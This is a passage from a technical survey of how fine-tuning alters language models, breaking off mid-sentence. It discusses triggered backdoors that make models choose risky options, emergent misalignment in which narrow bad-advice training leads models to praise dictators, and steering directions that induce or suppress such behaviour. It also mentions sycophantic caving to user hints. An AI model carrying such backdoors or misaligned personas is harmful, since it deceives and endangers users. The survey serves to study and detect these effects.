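A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Wang and colleagues trained models to choose the risky option when the trigger was present and the safe one otherwise. They found that adding the same vector at the last token, with or without the trigger, gave the right choice on nearly all new examples of the same kind. This is surprising because a fixed vector seems unable to produce a different choice in each case.

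Attention offers a possible explanation. Suppose x is the activation at the last token, v the added vector, W_Q an attention head's query matrix and k_j the key at position j. Leaving aside normalisation, the score for position j becomes

(x + v)W_Q · k_j = xW_Q · k_j + vW_Q · k_j

The last term depends on the key. If v makes it large for the trigger's key, the last token attends to the trigger whenever it is present, and may copy information from it that favours the risky option. Preliminary evidence supports this explanation. When the experimenters restored the original queries at the last token in all layers, the trigger stopped working.

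Conditional behaviour therefore doesn't prove that fine-tuning installed a conditional mechanism, since later layers can turn a constant input into different effects. However, the experiment failed to show out-of-context reasoning, because neither the vector nor the low-rank update enabled the model to report that it had a backdoor.

### Traces on unrelated text

A constant shift should be visible even on text that has nothing to do with the training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for one in 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and others had learned to give bad advice, to love cats or to play a game with a secret word. The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 web texts and averaged the difference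 in activations at each of the first five tokens:

δ_j = average of (h_fine-tuned,j − h_original,j)

Differences that depend on the particular text should largely cancel out. To interpret the remaining difference, δ, the researchers inserted it into a prompt designed to make the model name the word that a vector represents. They also added δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the prompt produced words such as "Culinary". When asked for a joke with δ added, the same model wrote about a cake-baking method.

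An AI agent based on GPT-5 then used these results and five test prompts to try to work out what each model had been trained for. It identified the broad subject for 91 per cent of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts.

A readable δ shows that the change has a constant part but not how much that part matters. To test this, Minder and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along δ with the original model's and left all other directions unchanged. This made three models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data and two of them better at predicting ordinary web text. The third model's result on web text was hard to interpret because replacing activations along other directions also disrupted the model.

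The researchers suspect that the traces come from overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. Adding unrelated text should remove this advantage. One web text for every ten fine-tuning texts was enough to weaken the traces substantially, and with equal numbers the agents' average grade was no higher than the grade for finding the broad subject. Mixing in web text also made Llama 3.2 1B learn the false facts less well, but this effect was considerably smaller in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B. These two models could evidently learn much of the content without a strong constant shift, so fine-tuning must contribute more than the shift.

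Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, describe a similar concentration in ten narrowly fine-tuned models. They learned a shared dictionary of directions for each model and its original, and report that the effects of fine-tuning typically lie in one or two of those directions. Their method favours such a result because it allows relatively few directions to be active in explaining the difference between the two models.

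Minder and colleagues found weaker traces after broader training. Training for a specialist domain left traces that were still partly detectable, while chat training left minimal traces or none. Chat data cover many subjects, so constantly representing any one of them isn't useful. There might still be a constant shift that doesn't correspond to a nameable subject, which these tests could miss.

### Tuning vectors in medical models

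In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) studied models specialised for medicine. They define a "tuning vector" as the fine-tuned weights minus the original weights, so it is a task vector, not an activation shift. They use a new name because domain training aims to improve several things at once, including exam accuracy, writing and instruction following.

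To show that these vectors matter, they subtracted each one from its fine-tuned model and measured how much performance dropped. The subtraction should just restore the original model. The table gives average accuracy on ten medical tests.

| Model family | Original (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | After subtraction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 69.5 | 72.4 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 75.2 | 80.2 | 74.4 |
| Phi-3.5 | 78.9 | 79.3 | 78.9 |

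The Qwen and Phi models behaved roughly as expected. The edited Llama model scored 44 points below the original model, and removing the vector can't explain that gap. The prompting may be the cause, because the researchers prompted the edited model in the same way as the fine-tuned one, and only 55 per cent of the edited model's answers had a valid format.

Tanwar and colleagues also measured how much of each matrix's change lay along the original matrix's main output directions. The share was 0.75 or more for attention matrices, but 0.20 to 0.46 for the two feed-forward matrices that determine which neurons activate. The researchers conclude that domain training adds new directions mainly in these two matrices. The shape of the two matrices may explain part of this pattern, as with the key matrices in the refusal experiments.

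If domain training changes which neurons respond to which inputs, adding a single vector to the activations might not reproduce the effect. The study didn't test this. Its evidence that the weights changed in a structured way doesn't show how much the effect on activations varied between inputs.

### A shared direction in emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment may be a fixed shift, because training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour on almost every subject. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, a model may praise dictators when asked about subjects other than programming. If such training pushes a model towards one general concept, then training on different kinds of bad examples should shift activations in the same direction.

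Soligo, Turner and colleagues reported such a direction in 2025. They computed it from the activations h of a misaligned model as

v = average h for misaligned answers − average h for aligned answers

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the directions from models trained on different datasets had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Intervening along these directions could also induce or reduce misalignment. But each direction comes from comparing two kinds of answer within one model, not a fine-tuned model with its original. The directions could be similar only because the models represent harmful answers in similar ways.

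There is better evidence that fine-tuning uses something the original model already represents. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many directions, with only a few active at once. The direction that best steered the original model towards misalignment was strongly active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and was also active on jailbreak prompts that try to give the assistant a different character. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found that fine-tuning amplified related directions in four open models. Steering with a single direction made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and could bring misaligned models' rate of such answers back to near its level before fine-tuning.

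In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same answers twice before any harmful fine-tuning, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with one describing the speaker as careful. The differences in activations defined a small set of directions, which overlapped across four subject areas far more than chance would predict. Adding these directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. Removing them from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions had no effect.

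Removing the directions also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach. The model may therefore not have learned to give the bad advice at all, in which case we can learn little from the zero about why such advice generalises. Adding the directions to the original model is stronger evidence because it involved no harmful training, though all of these results come from one model.

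A single direction may also be too few to capture the effect of fine-tuning. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that adding vectors to models' activations made the models broadly misaligned without harmful fine-tuning. In Qwen3.5-27B, keeping more dimensions of these vectors strengthened the effect, although a few dimensions accounted for most of it.

Models that share a direction might still produce it through different components. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, examined three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the residual stream along the fine-tuned model's misalignment direction. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three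 models. The researchers then replaced the outputs of each fine-tuned model's top five heads with the original model's.

| Training data | Misaligned answers (%) | With top five heads replaced (%) | With random heads replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The rates come from only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. More than half of the medical model's misaligned answers remained, so other components must contribute. The overlap between the models may be somewhat inflated because the experimenters estimated every direction from answers written by the medical model.

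### Where the shared direction fails

The shared direction depends on the kind of training data. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, Li, Dai and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.77 between the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between those for bad medical advice and insecure code. Format explains part of the difference. When they rewrote the medical advice as code and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on it, the resulting direction had a similarity of only 0.46 with the direction from the original advice.

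Dissimilar vectors had the same effect in the out-of-context experiments, so low similarity isn't decisive. Intervening on the medical model gives stronger evidence. Removing its own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3 per cent. The same direction evidently doesn't control misalignment in both models, though comparing these results with the effect of removing random directions would help to rule out general damage to the model as an explanation.

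The strength of the effect also varies from prompt to prompt. For 12 combinations of model and training data, Li, Dai and colleagues measured how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. The farther a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be (average rank correlation −0.73). For the three advice datasets, the nearer prompts were also more open-ended, which may leave more room for harmful answers, but this was not the case for insecure code.

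Instructing models to act evil didn't consistently produce this relationship, so the researchers reject the idea that fine-tuning simply gives a model a general evil persona. Their result is weaker evidence against a fixed shift, because the backdoor experiment showed that the same vector can have different effects on different inputs. One could test for a fixed shift by adding a fixed vector to the original model and checking whether its answers vary with distance in the same way.

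### Vectors taken from prompts

Results for in-context vectors, which come from worked examples in a prompt, give another reason for caution. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested two kinds on up to 36 models, with tasks such as finding antonyms, naming capitals and translating words. Both kinds change an activation h according to

h_new = αh + λv

The first kind, a function vector, is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads and is added to the activation (α = 1). The second kind is a complete activation from a prompt with worked examples and replaces the existing activation (α = 0).

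The researchers counted a vector as successful if it recovered at least 90 per cent of the accuracy that five worked examples gave. Function vectors succeeded in 20 per cent of the combinations of model and task with standard settings, and in 52 per cent after a search for better settings. The second kind of vector succeeded in 35 per cent. Some models responded poorly at every layer, and the best layer differed widely between models and tasks.

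These failures are only partly relevant to shifts learned in training. An in-context vector is extracted from the activations a model produces on a prompt, and it isn't adjusted to reduce errors on the task. Training makes that adjustment, so it may find a vector that works where extraction fails. The variation between models is more relevant. Da Silva and colleagues found no clear architectural reason for most of it, so it is risky to assume that a shift found in Gemma 3 12B, even a trained one, has a counterpart in other models.

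## The input alignment account: connecting queries to knowledge already learned

A base model often answers a question correctly when a few worked examples come before it, yet fails when a user simply asks. The examples contain no facts about the question, so the model must already have the knowledge but be unable to use it reliably. According to the input alignment account, fine-tuning connects questions asked in a certain form to what the model learned in pre-training. If this is right, training data that conflict with the model's knowledge should help little, and data that match it should work well even when they are factually wrong.

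### Training on answers the model already gives

Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning or Self-aligning?*, tested this prediction with multiple-choice questions on medicine, history, engineering and law. They put each question to four base models (LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and Mistral-7B) after five worked examples. If a model chose an option with a confidence above 0.5, they treated that option as its existing knowledge. For each model and subject, they then built three training sets of equal size:

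- The harmonious set has questions the model answered correctly, with the correct answers.
- The incompatible set has questions the model answered wrongly, with the correct answers.
- The self-aligning set has the same questions as the incompatible set, with the model's own wrong answers.

Every answer came with an explanation, and the researchers mixed in an equal amount of general instruction data. They tested the fine-tuned models on new questions from the same collection, on questions about the same subject from a standard test called MMLU, and on MMLU questions about other subjects.

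On the three types of test, models trained on harmonious data scored an average of 11.27, 14.58 and 14.57 percentage points higher than those trained on incompatible data. This comparison is not entirely fair, because the two sets contain different questions. The harmonious questions are by construction easier for the model, and they may also be clearer or contain fewer marking errors.

Comparing the incompatible and self-aligning sets avoids this problem. Training on the model's own wrong answers worked better than training on correct ones in 45 of 48 comparisons, with average gains of 5.25, 9.78 and 6.97 points. The three exceptions were LLaMA-2-7B in engineering, tested on MMLU questions about the same subject, and LLaMA-2-7B in law and LLaMA-2-13B in medicine, both tested on new questions from the same collection.

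The table gives accuracy on MMLU questions about the training subject, averaged over the four subjects. The last column is from a further experiment in which Ren and colleagues added a short passage with the necessary facts to each incompatible training question.

| Base model | Harmonious (%) | Self-aligning (%) | Incompatible (%) | Incompatible, facts supplied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 43.8 | 37.5 | 33.8 | 43.7 |
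| LLaMA-2-13B | 56.0 | 52.2 | 37.4 | 49.5 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 67.7 | 66.6 | 58.6 | – |
| Mistral-7B | 56.5 | 48.3 | 35.9 | 43.5 |

Guessing would give 25 per cent on MMLU, and some models trained on incompatible data scored close to that. Mistral-7B scored 29.4 per cent on history after such training and 50.1 per cent after training on its own mistakes. The correct answers in the incompatible data therefore failed to teach the model new history and made it much worse at using the history it already knew.

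One possible reason, which has little to do with knowledge, is that the right answer in the incompatible set is never the option the model would have chosen, so the model can lower its loss by learning to avoid its first choice. That habit would hurt its accuracy on every subject, including those it was not trained on. In addition, the base model wrote the explanations for its own wrong answers, while GPT-3.5 or the original dataset provided those for the correct ones. The self-aligning data therefore matched the model in wording as well as in content, and a conflict of facts can't entirely explain the gap between the two sets.

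Supplying the facts during training, but not during testing, raised average accuracy across all three types of test by 4.0 to 9.5 points. Ren and colleagues reason that the model could then learn how to answer without learning conflicting facts. The result also fits the avoidance explanation, since a passage that supports the correct option probably makes that option the model's first choice.

### Consistency before and after training

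Fine-tuning usually worked best when the training set mixed the model's own answers with incompatible ones, so agreement with existing knowledge cannot be all that matters. Ren and colleagues therefore measured how far fine-tuning had changed the models' answers.

For each test question, they ranked the options by the base model's probabilities with worked examples in the prompt and by the fine-tuned model's probabilities without examples, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. Across 96 fine-tuned models, they tested whether a higher average correlation went with higher accuracy, controlling for the base model's accuracy. The table shows the resulting partial rank correlations.

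| Base model | Same collection | Same subject, MMLU | Other subjects, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| All three | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.48 |

The correlations for LLaMA-2-7B were not statistically significant. Ren and colleagues conclude that effective instruction tuning means keeping the model's knowledge consistent, but a correlation can't establish this. If fine-tuning adds no knowledge and scrambles some of the model's answers, more scrambling will lower both accuracy and agreement, whatever its cause.

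Agreement also depends on how one measures it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the probabilities, not just their order. For LLaMA-2-13B, the divergence from the base model was 0.68 after self-aligning training and 0.34 after incompatible training, although the self-aligned models were far more accurate. The best mixture had a divergence of 0.18. The researchers suggest that training only on the model's own answers makes it overconfident. Overconfidence changes the probabilities but can leave their order intact, which would explain why accuracy held up.

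Ren and colleagues compared only answers and probabilities, not weights or activations, so their results don't show how fine-tuning connects a question to stored knowledge or which parts of the network make the connection.

### Inferring the task from the prompt

One way fine-tuning might work is by changing how the model interprets the prompt. Given "What is the capital of Egypt?", a base model could answer or continue with another quiz question, since its training data contain both. Kotha and colleagues proposed in 2023 that fine-tuning shifts which task the model infers from a prompt. If so, a model could stop or start performing a task with no change in its ability to do it.

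Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) provide evidence on this idea in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* They extracted function vectors, one of the two kinds of in-context vector described earlier, from written instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city" instead of worked examples. To find the relevant heads, they replaced the instruction with uninformative text, restored one head's usual output at a time and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They built the vector from the 20 heads that raised it most. Inserting this vector while a model processed a question with no instruction raised average accuracy on about 50 simple tasks from below 20 per cent to above 50 per cent in the best models.

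In OLMo-2-7B, which has public checkpoints from each stage of training, these vectors became more effective after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference training. The final stage, reinforcement learning, made little difference. Davidson and colleagues also inserted vectors from fine-tuned models into the corresponding base models. Three base models then came close to the accuracy of the fine-tuned models given the same vectors, but the Llama-3.2 models showed little or no benefit.

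The transfer is better evidence for input alignment than the question-answering scores, because it changed no weights in the base models. Those three models could evidently do the tasks once a vector specified the task, but they lacked a good way to derive that vector from an instruction. However, the tasks were as simple as naming a capital, and the experiment doesn't explain how fine-tuning enables a model to build the vector.

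The form of the prompt alone can bring out an existing behaviour. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied "caving", where a model abandons a correct answer after a hint such as "I think the answer is B". Most of the base models they tested already followed such hints in plain text. In the chat format used for assistants, most of them rarely answered correctly even without a hint, so there were few correct answers for a hint to change.

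After fine-tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no hints, the Llama-3.1-8B base model caved to hints in chat format at least as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. Replacing the outputs of eight attention heads with those produced without the hint reversed 54 to 73 per cent of the changed answers. The training had apparently linked the chat format to a mechanism already in the base model. However, copying the base model's query and output weights for such heads into fine-tuned models hardly affected caving.

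A prompt could produce part of the same effect without training. The base model caved on 46 per cent of the questions it could answer when Gupta and colleagues placed eight unrelated dialogue turns before each question, and on none when they presented the same text without chat roles.

Some evidence also suggests that instruction tuning strengthens the use of stored knowledge in particular. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) gave models short statements that contradicted what they had learned in pre-training. Instruction-tuned models rejected these statements far more often than base models did, using largely the same attention heads.

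### Attention to instruction words

A second possibility is that fine-tuning makes the instruction a stronger influence on every word of the answer. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, compared LLaMA with Vicuna, an instruction-tuned version of it. They defined the importance of a prompt word x for a response word y as the drop in the probability of y when x is missing:

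I(x, y) = p(y | context) − p(y | context without x)

They estimated this drop from gradients, rescaled it so that different response words were comparable and discarded small values. To measure how widely a prompt word's influence spreads, they divided the sum of its scores s₁, s₂ and so on by a norm that gives more weight to large scores:

density = Σ s_m / (Σ s_m⁴)^(1/4)

A word that influences only one response word has a density of 1, whereas one that influences 16 words equally has a density of 8. (The published figures are lower because of a further normalisation.)

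Instruction words had a higher density when Vicuna followed the instruction than when it didn't, for example 1.46 against 0.93 on one of three test sets. Their density was also higher in Vicuna than in LLaMA on all three sets, most clearly on one where it was 1.56 against 1.27. However, Wu and colleagues calculated each model's scores on its own responses. If LLaMA repeats an email it should have analysed, the instruction will have little influence on the words it produces. The difference in density may therefore result from following instructions rather than explain how the model does it.

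Their other two findings concern the weights. After instruction tuning, more attention heads linked other words to instruction verbs, especially in the lower and middle layers, but there was no similar increase for common verbs. In the feed-forward layers, the researchers extracted the main directions of the weight vectors and interpreted each as a concept. After tuning, more of these concepts suited tasks such as writing, coding and mathematics, but their distribution across linguistic levels such as syntax and semantics stayed the same. Wu and colleagues describe this as "slightly rotating" existing knowledge towards what users ask for. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) cites the same findings as a sign of deep change in the model's representations, which is a stronger reading.

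Interventions give better evidence that attention to the instruction matters. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) describes three ways to shift attention towards the instruction while the model writes, and reports that such interventions improve instruction following. One adds a constant b to the attention scores of all instruction tokens, which multiplies their weights by e^b before normalization. These results show that more attention to the instruction can help, but not that fine-tuning works by increasing it.

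### Changing keys or values

Describing feed-forward layers as key-value memories, where keys select memories and values hold their content, makes the account more precise. If fine-tuning mainly teaches a model when to use what it knows, changing the keys should work better than changing the values.

For an input x and a memory with key k and value v, the two kinds of change alter the layer's output by

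[f(x · k_new) − f(x · k)] v for a new key, and f(x · k) (v_new − v) for a new value

Changing a memory's key changes how strongly each input activates it, but not its content v. If v is changed instead, the memory returns different content for every input that activates it, including unrelated ones.

*Empirical Study on Updating Key-Value Memories in Transformer Feed-Forward Layers* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared changing keys with changing values by editing single facts, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Seattle. In the language model GPT-J, both methods always produced the new answer to the original prompt and nearly always did so for paraphrases. Changing keys affected unrelated prompts less, scoring 28.9 out of 100 for leaving their answers unchanged, compared with 6.0 for changing values, though both scores are low. In the smaller GPT-2 XL, changing values did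 slightly better on this measure for one edit (68.3 against 66.2), although changing keys generalised better to paraphrases.

They also trained low-rank updates to Llama-2-7B on six tasks. Llama-2 has two key matrices in each feed-forward layer. With rank-8 updates, average accuracy was 68.1 per cent when they trained one key matrix, 68.3 per cent when they trained the other, and 63.0 per cent when they trained the value matrix. With rank 16, the figures were 67.0, 68.2 and 59.8 per cent. Results varied by task, and at rank 8 training the value matrix was clearly best for classifying news.

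The experiment closest to the input alignment account found almost no difference between updating the key matrices and updating the value matrix. After instruction tuning on a general dataset, MMLU accuracy was 46.8 and 47.0 per cent with updates to the key matrices and 46.3 per cent with updates to the value matrix. Even a clear difference in which matrix is better to train wouldn't establish which matrix produces the effects of fine-tuning when all of them can change. Tanwar and colleagues' medical models are relevant because all their weights could change, and the two key matrices had the most new directions of the feed-forward matrices.

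### Keeping only the attention updates

In *TAIA*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2024) drew a different practical conclusion from the idea that feed-forward layers store knowledge and attention helps the model follow instructions. They train all the weights, then restore the feed-forward layers to their original values and keep only the changes to attention. If fine-tuning on unsuitable data mainly damages stored knowledge, this should undo the damage while keeping the improved access to that knowledge.

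The table gives average accuracy on seven tests of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge. The researchers trained low-rank updates on Alpaca-GPT4, a set of general instructions, or on CoT-Collection, a set of step-by-step reasoning examples.

| Model | Before tuning (%) | Alpaca-GPT4, all updates (%) | Alpaca-GPT4, attention only (%) | CoT-Collection, all updates (%) | CoT-Collection, attention only (%) |
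|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 30.6 | 33.0 | 35.2 | 27.7 | 35.5 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 47.1 | 46.5 | 51.3 | 33.9 | 48.6 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 33.7 | 37.8 | 39.1 | 36.0 | 38.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 53.8 | 52.0 | 54.5 | 47.0 | 51.7 |

Removing the feed-forward updates helped in every case. The clearest example is Qwen1.5-7B, which lost 13 points when trained on CoT-Collection but gained a little when it kept only the attention updates. LLaMA3-8B, trained on the same data, still did worse than before tuning, so the attention updates were not always beneficial. Removing any part of a harmful update also brings the weights closer to their original values, so some of the improvement could come from making a smaller change, regardless of which part was removed.

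A simple division of labour also doesn't explain why training attention alone worked much worse. When Jiang and colleagues froze the feed-forward layers from the start, the model scored far below its original performance on a test with partly unsuitable training data. They argue that attention has too few non-linear operations to learn well alone. The feed-forward layers may instead learn what is specific to the training data, leaving attention to learn what carries over to other tasks. Under either explanation, the attention updates depended on feed-forward changes that the final model does not contain.

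This may be compatible with Qiu and colleagues' finding that feed-forward keys are good weights to train, although the two seem to conflict. Qiu and colleagues tested their models mainly on the tasks they had trained them for, whereas Jiang and colleagues were interested in tests that differed from the training data. Feed-forward changes could improve results on the first kind of test and worsen them on the second.

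### Following instructions without training on them

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, found that fine-tuning still largely works when the queries are removed from the training data. This would not be expected if fine-tuning connects queries to knowledge. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B on 1,030 good responses, leaving each instruction blank. Another language model then compared the results with those of models trained on both instructions and responses, a test in which equally good models would each win half the comparisons. The response-only models won 43.3 and 43.7 per cent, while the untuned base models won 2.4 and 4.7 per cent.

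The researchers checked some simple explanations for the result. Fewer than a tenth of the responses began by restating the instruction, and when the researchers approximately removed these restatements, the result for OLMo barely changed. Replacing the labels for "user" and "assistant" with meaningless ones also made little difference for Llama.

Bayes' rule suggests how training on responses alone could work. For an instruction x and a response y,

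p(y | x) ∝ p(y) · p(x | y)

Training on responses raises p(y) for text that looks like a good answer. If the base model already has a reasonable estimate of p(x | y), the probability of an instruction given a response, then responses that fit the instruction will become likely without any training on instruction-response pairs.

Hewitt and colleagues tested whether the link exists before fine-tuning by checking how often a model gives an instruction's own response a higher probability than a response to a different, randomly chosen instruction. The Llama base model did so 80.4 per cent of the time and the instruction-tuned one 77.4 per cent. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5 and 74.3 per cent. The test is easy, since recognising the topic is often enough to tell a recipe from a biography, but instruction tuning didn't improve either model's score.

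The researchers also trained models on a single task, such as writing poems, compared them with instruction-tuned models in the same way, and found that even good general responses were unnecessary.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B, wins (%) | OLMo-7B, wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Python code | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Mathematics problems | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
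| Chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |

A model trained on mathematics problems answered ordinary questions in ordinary prose, then added the four hash marks and a number that end every solution in its training data. It used the full mathematical style only for questions close to those it had trained on. Models trained on chess were the exception, answering almost everything with a chess game.

Hewitt and colleagues tested how simple the necessary change can be by writing one by hand. They multiplied the base model's probability for each next word by a factor set by three rules, then rescaled the results to add up to one. The first rule makes ending the response gradually more likely, the second changes the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts, and the third penalises words the response has already used. None of the rules depends on the instruction's content. With all three, Llama-2-7B won 24.4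 per cent of its comparisons. It won 10.4 per cent without the first rule, 16.3 per cent without the second and 14.3 per cent without the third.

In these results, the base models already associated instructions with suitable responses, as the input alignment account requires. But the results weaken the account's claim that fine-tuning works by connecting queries to existing knowledge, because fine-tuning didn't have to teach this connection and much of its effect came from changing which kinds of text the model tends to produce. That would make "input alignment" a misleading name for at least some instruction tuning, since the important change would be in the model's outputs.

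Defenders of the account can reply that instruction tuning still beat every alternative. The single-task models and the hand-written rules won less than a third of their comparisons, so training on a broad range of instructions and responses adds something. The comparisons judged the overall quality of responses, whereas Ren and colleagues measured how accurately models answered factual questions. A model can learn to write helpful-looking answers without getting better at retrieving facts. The pre-training data could also have included instructions, especially for Llama-2, whose data are not public. But OLMo gave similar results, and its developers did not intentionally include any.

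### Different activations under few-shot prompting

Another objection is that if fine-tuning merely gives a model direct access to what few-shot prompting brings out, the two should produce similar activations. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025), in *IA2*, compared them in Qwen3 and Llama-3.2 models. They gave each model worked examples in the prompt, then fine-tuned a copy on the same examples and ran the copy without them in the prompt. The outputs of the attention layers were more alike near the beginning and end of the network but differed considerably in the middle.

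They then added a step before ordinary fine-tuning, training the model to reproduce, without any worked examples, the activations it had when the examples were present. For Qwen3-4B with four examples, this raised accuracy at classifying the sentiment of film reviews from 65.2 to 90.4 per cent, compared with 85.4 per cent for few-shot prompting. On school mathematics problems, it raised accuracy from 70.9 to 73.6 per cent, still below the 76.4 per cent for few-shot prompting. The model's activations therefore contained something useful that ordinary fine-tuning missed.

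Mishra and colleagues also report that the weight changes from ordinary fine-tuning were almost orthogonal to those from the preparatory step. As with task vectors, this is weak evidence by itself, because random changes would be almost orthogonal too. The changes from the full two-step method overlapped with those from the preparatory step by 39 per cent on average, but some overlap is expected because the two-step method starts from the weights that the preparatory step produced.

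The difference in activations rules out a strong version of the account, in which fine-tuning reproduces the process that worked examples trigger, but not a weaker version, in which both methods draw on the same knowledge in different ways. The attention layers have to process any worked examples in the prompt, so their outputs would differ somewhat even if the model then retrieved the same facts. Davidson and colleagues likewise found that instructions and worked examples relied on mostly different attention heads, with four to seven of the top 20 in common in the main models they examined, even though both kinds of prompt could lead to the same answer.

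The experiments also used very small training sets, which fine-tuning easily overfits. On one news classification task, the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.52 after fine-tuning and 0.13 with few-shot prompting. Training on thousands of varied instructions might produce activations closer to those from prompting. The effect of worked examples can at least be built into a model. *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples* (2026) does this by fitting a correction to the output of the attention layers, without ordinary training of the model.

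### What few-shot answers measure

Ren and colleagues also use few-shot prompting to decide what a model knows. The result depends on which examples precede the question and in what order, so they kept only answers with a confidence above 0.5. This makes the classification more reliable but doesn't guarantee that a wrong answer reflects a false belief about the subject. A model may favour a particular option letter, misunderstand the question or know the fact in a form that five worked examples don't bring out. Some of the answers classed as incompatible with the model's knowledge may therefore have agreed with knowledge that the prompt didn't bring out.

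The confidence threshold also limits the incompatible set to questions that the model answered wrongly with high confidence, leaving out those for which it had no confident answer. Training on the correct answers therefore had to replace an existing answer, which may be harder and more damaging than adding a missing one. Poor results on these questions are evidence against using a small amount of fine-tuning to correct a model's confident mistakes, but they don't show whether training can add facts that the model lacks.

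## How one weight change fits all three descriptions, and where their predictions differ

In the wrapper account, fine-tuning acts after the original function, and in the input alignment account, it acts before it. The task vector account describes fine-tuning as the difference between the new and old weights. In a single linear layer, these can be three ways of writing the same update, so no experiment on the layer's inputs and outputs could distinguish them. Their predictions differ only in networks with several layers and non-linear steps between them.

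### One update written three ways

As an invented example, suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1). This doubles the first number and leaves the second unchanged. Fine-tuning then adds the rank-one update baᵀ to W, with a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 2). The update adds twice the first input number, a · x, to the second output number.

The new matrix, W′, has rows (2, 0) and (2, 1). The input (1, 0) used to give (2, 0) and now gives (2, 2). The input (0, 1) still gives (0, 1), because a · x is zero. There are three ways to write W′:

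- as a weight difference, W′ = W + baᵀ
- as a wrapper, W′ = GW, where G has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1)
- as a changed input, W′ = WP, where P has rows (1, 0) and (2, 1)

In the wrapper form, W still turns (1, 0) into (2, 0), and G then adds the first number to the second, giving (2, 2). G is the g in g∘f. In the changed-input form, P first turns (1, 0) into (1, 2), and the old matrix W then turns that into (2, 2). This corresponds to input alignment, where an old function receives a different query.

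Whenever W has an inverse, the same rewriting is possible:

W + baᵀ = (I + baᵀW⁻¹)W = W(I + W⁻¹baᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged.

Pruning and linear probing, two standard tests, can't distinguish these forms. Setting a single number to zero in baᵀ, G or P restores the old layer, so pruning succeeds on all three. A linear probe can also recover the old output from the new one by subtracting the first number from the second, which turns (2, 2) back into (2, 0). The probe would work even if the network had used the changed-input form, which never computes (2, 0) for this input.

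The forms differ when there are two updates. Let a second update add twice the second input number to the first output number. It has no effect on the input (1, 0), so adding both weight differences to W still gives (2, 2). But a wrapper acts on the layer's output, so as a wrapper the second update adds twice the second output number to the first. Applied after the first wrapper, it turns (2, 2) into (6, 2). Applying the wrappers in the opposite order gives (2, 2). The task vector account's claim that effects add up therefore doesn't follow from describing each update as a wrapper.

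### Layers that lose information

The rewriting requires W to have an inverse, because a wrapper can use only W's output, and a changed input can lead only to outputs W can produce. Suppose W had rows (2, 0) and (0, 0). It would then ignore the second input number and always output zero as its second number. No wrapper could reproduce an update that depended on the second input number, and no changed input could reproduce one that altered the second output number. Both updates could still be written as weight differences.

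Some training methods use one of these restricted forms deliberately. Yuan, Liu and Xu (2024), in *Bridging The Gap between Low-rank and Orthogonal Adaptation via Householder Reflection Adaptation*, freeze W and train a series of reflections that act on its input. With a single reflection, defined by a vector u of length 1, the new matrix is

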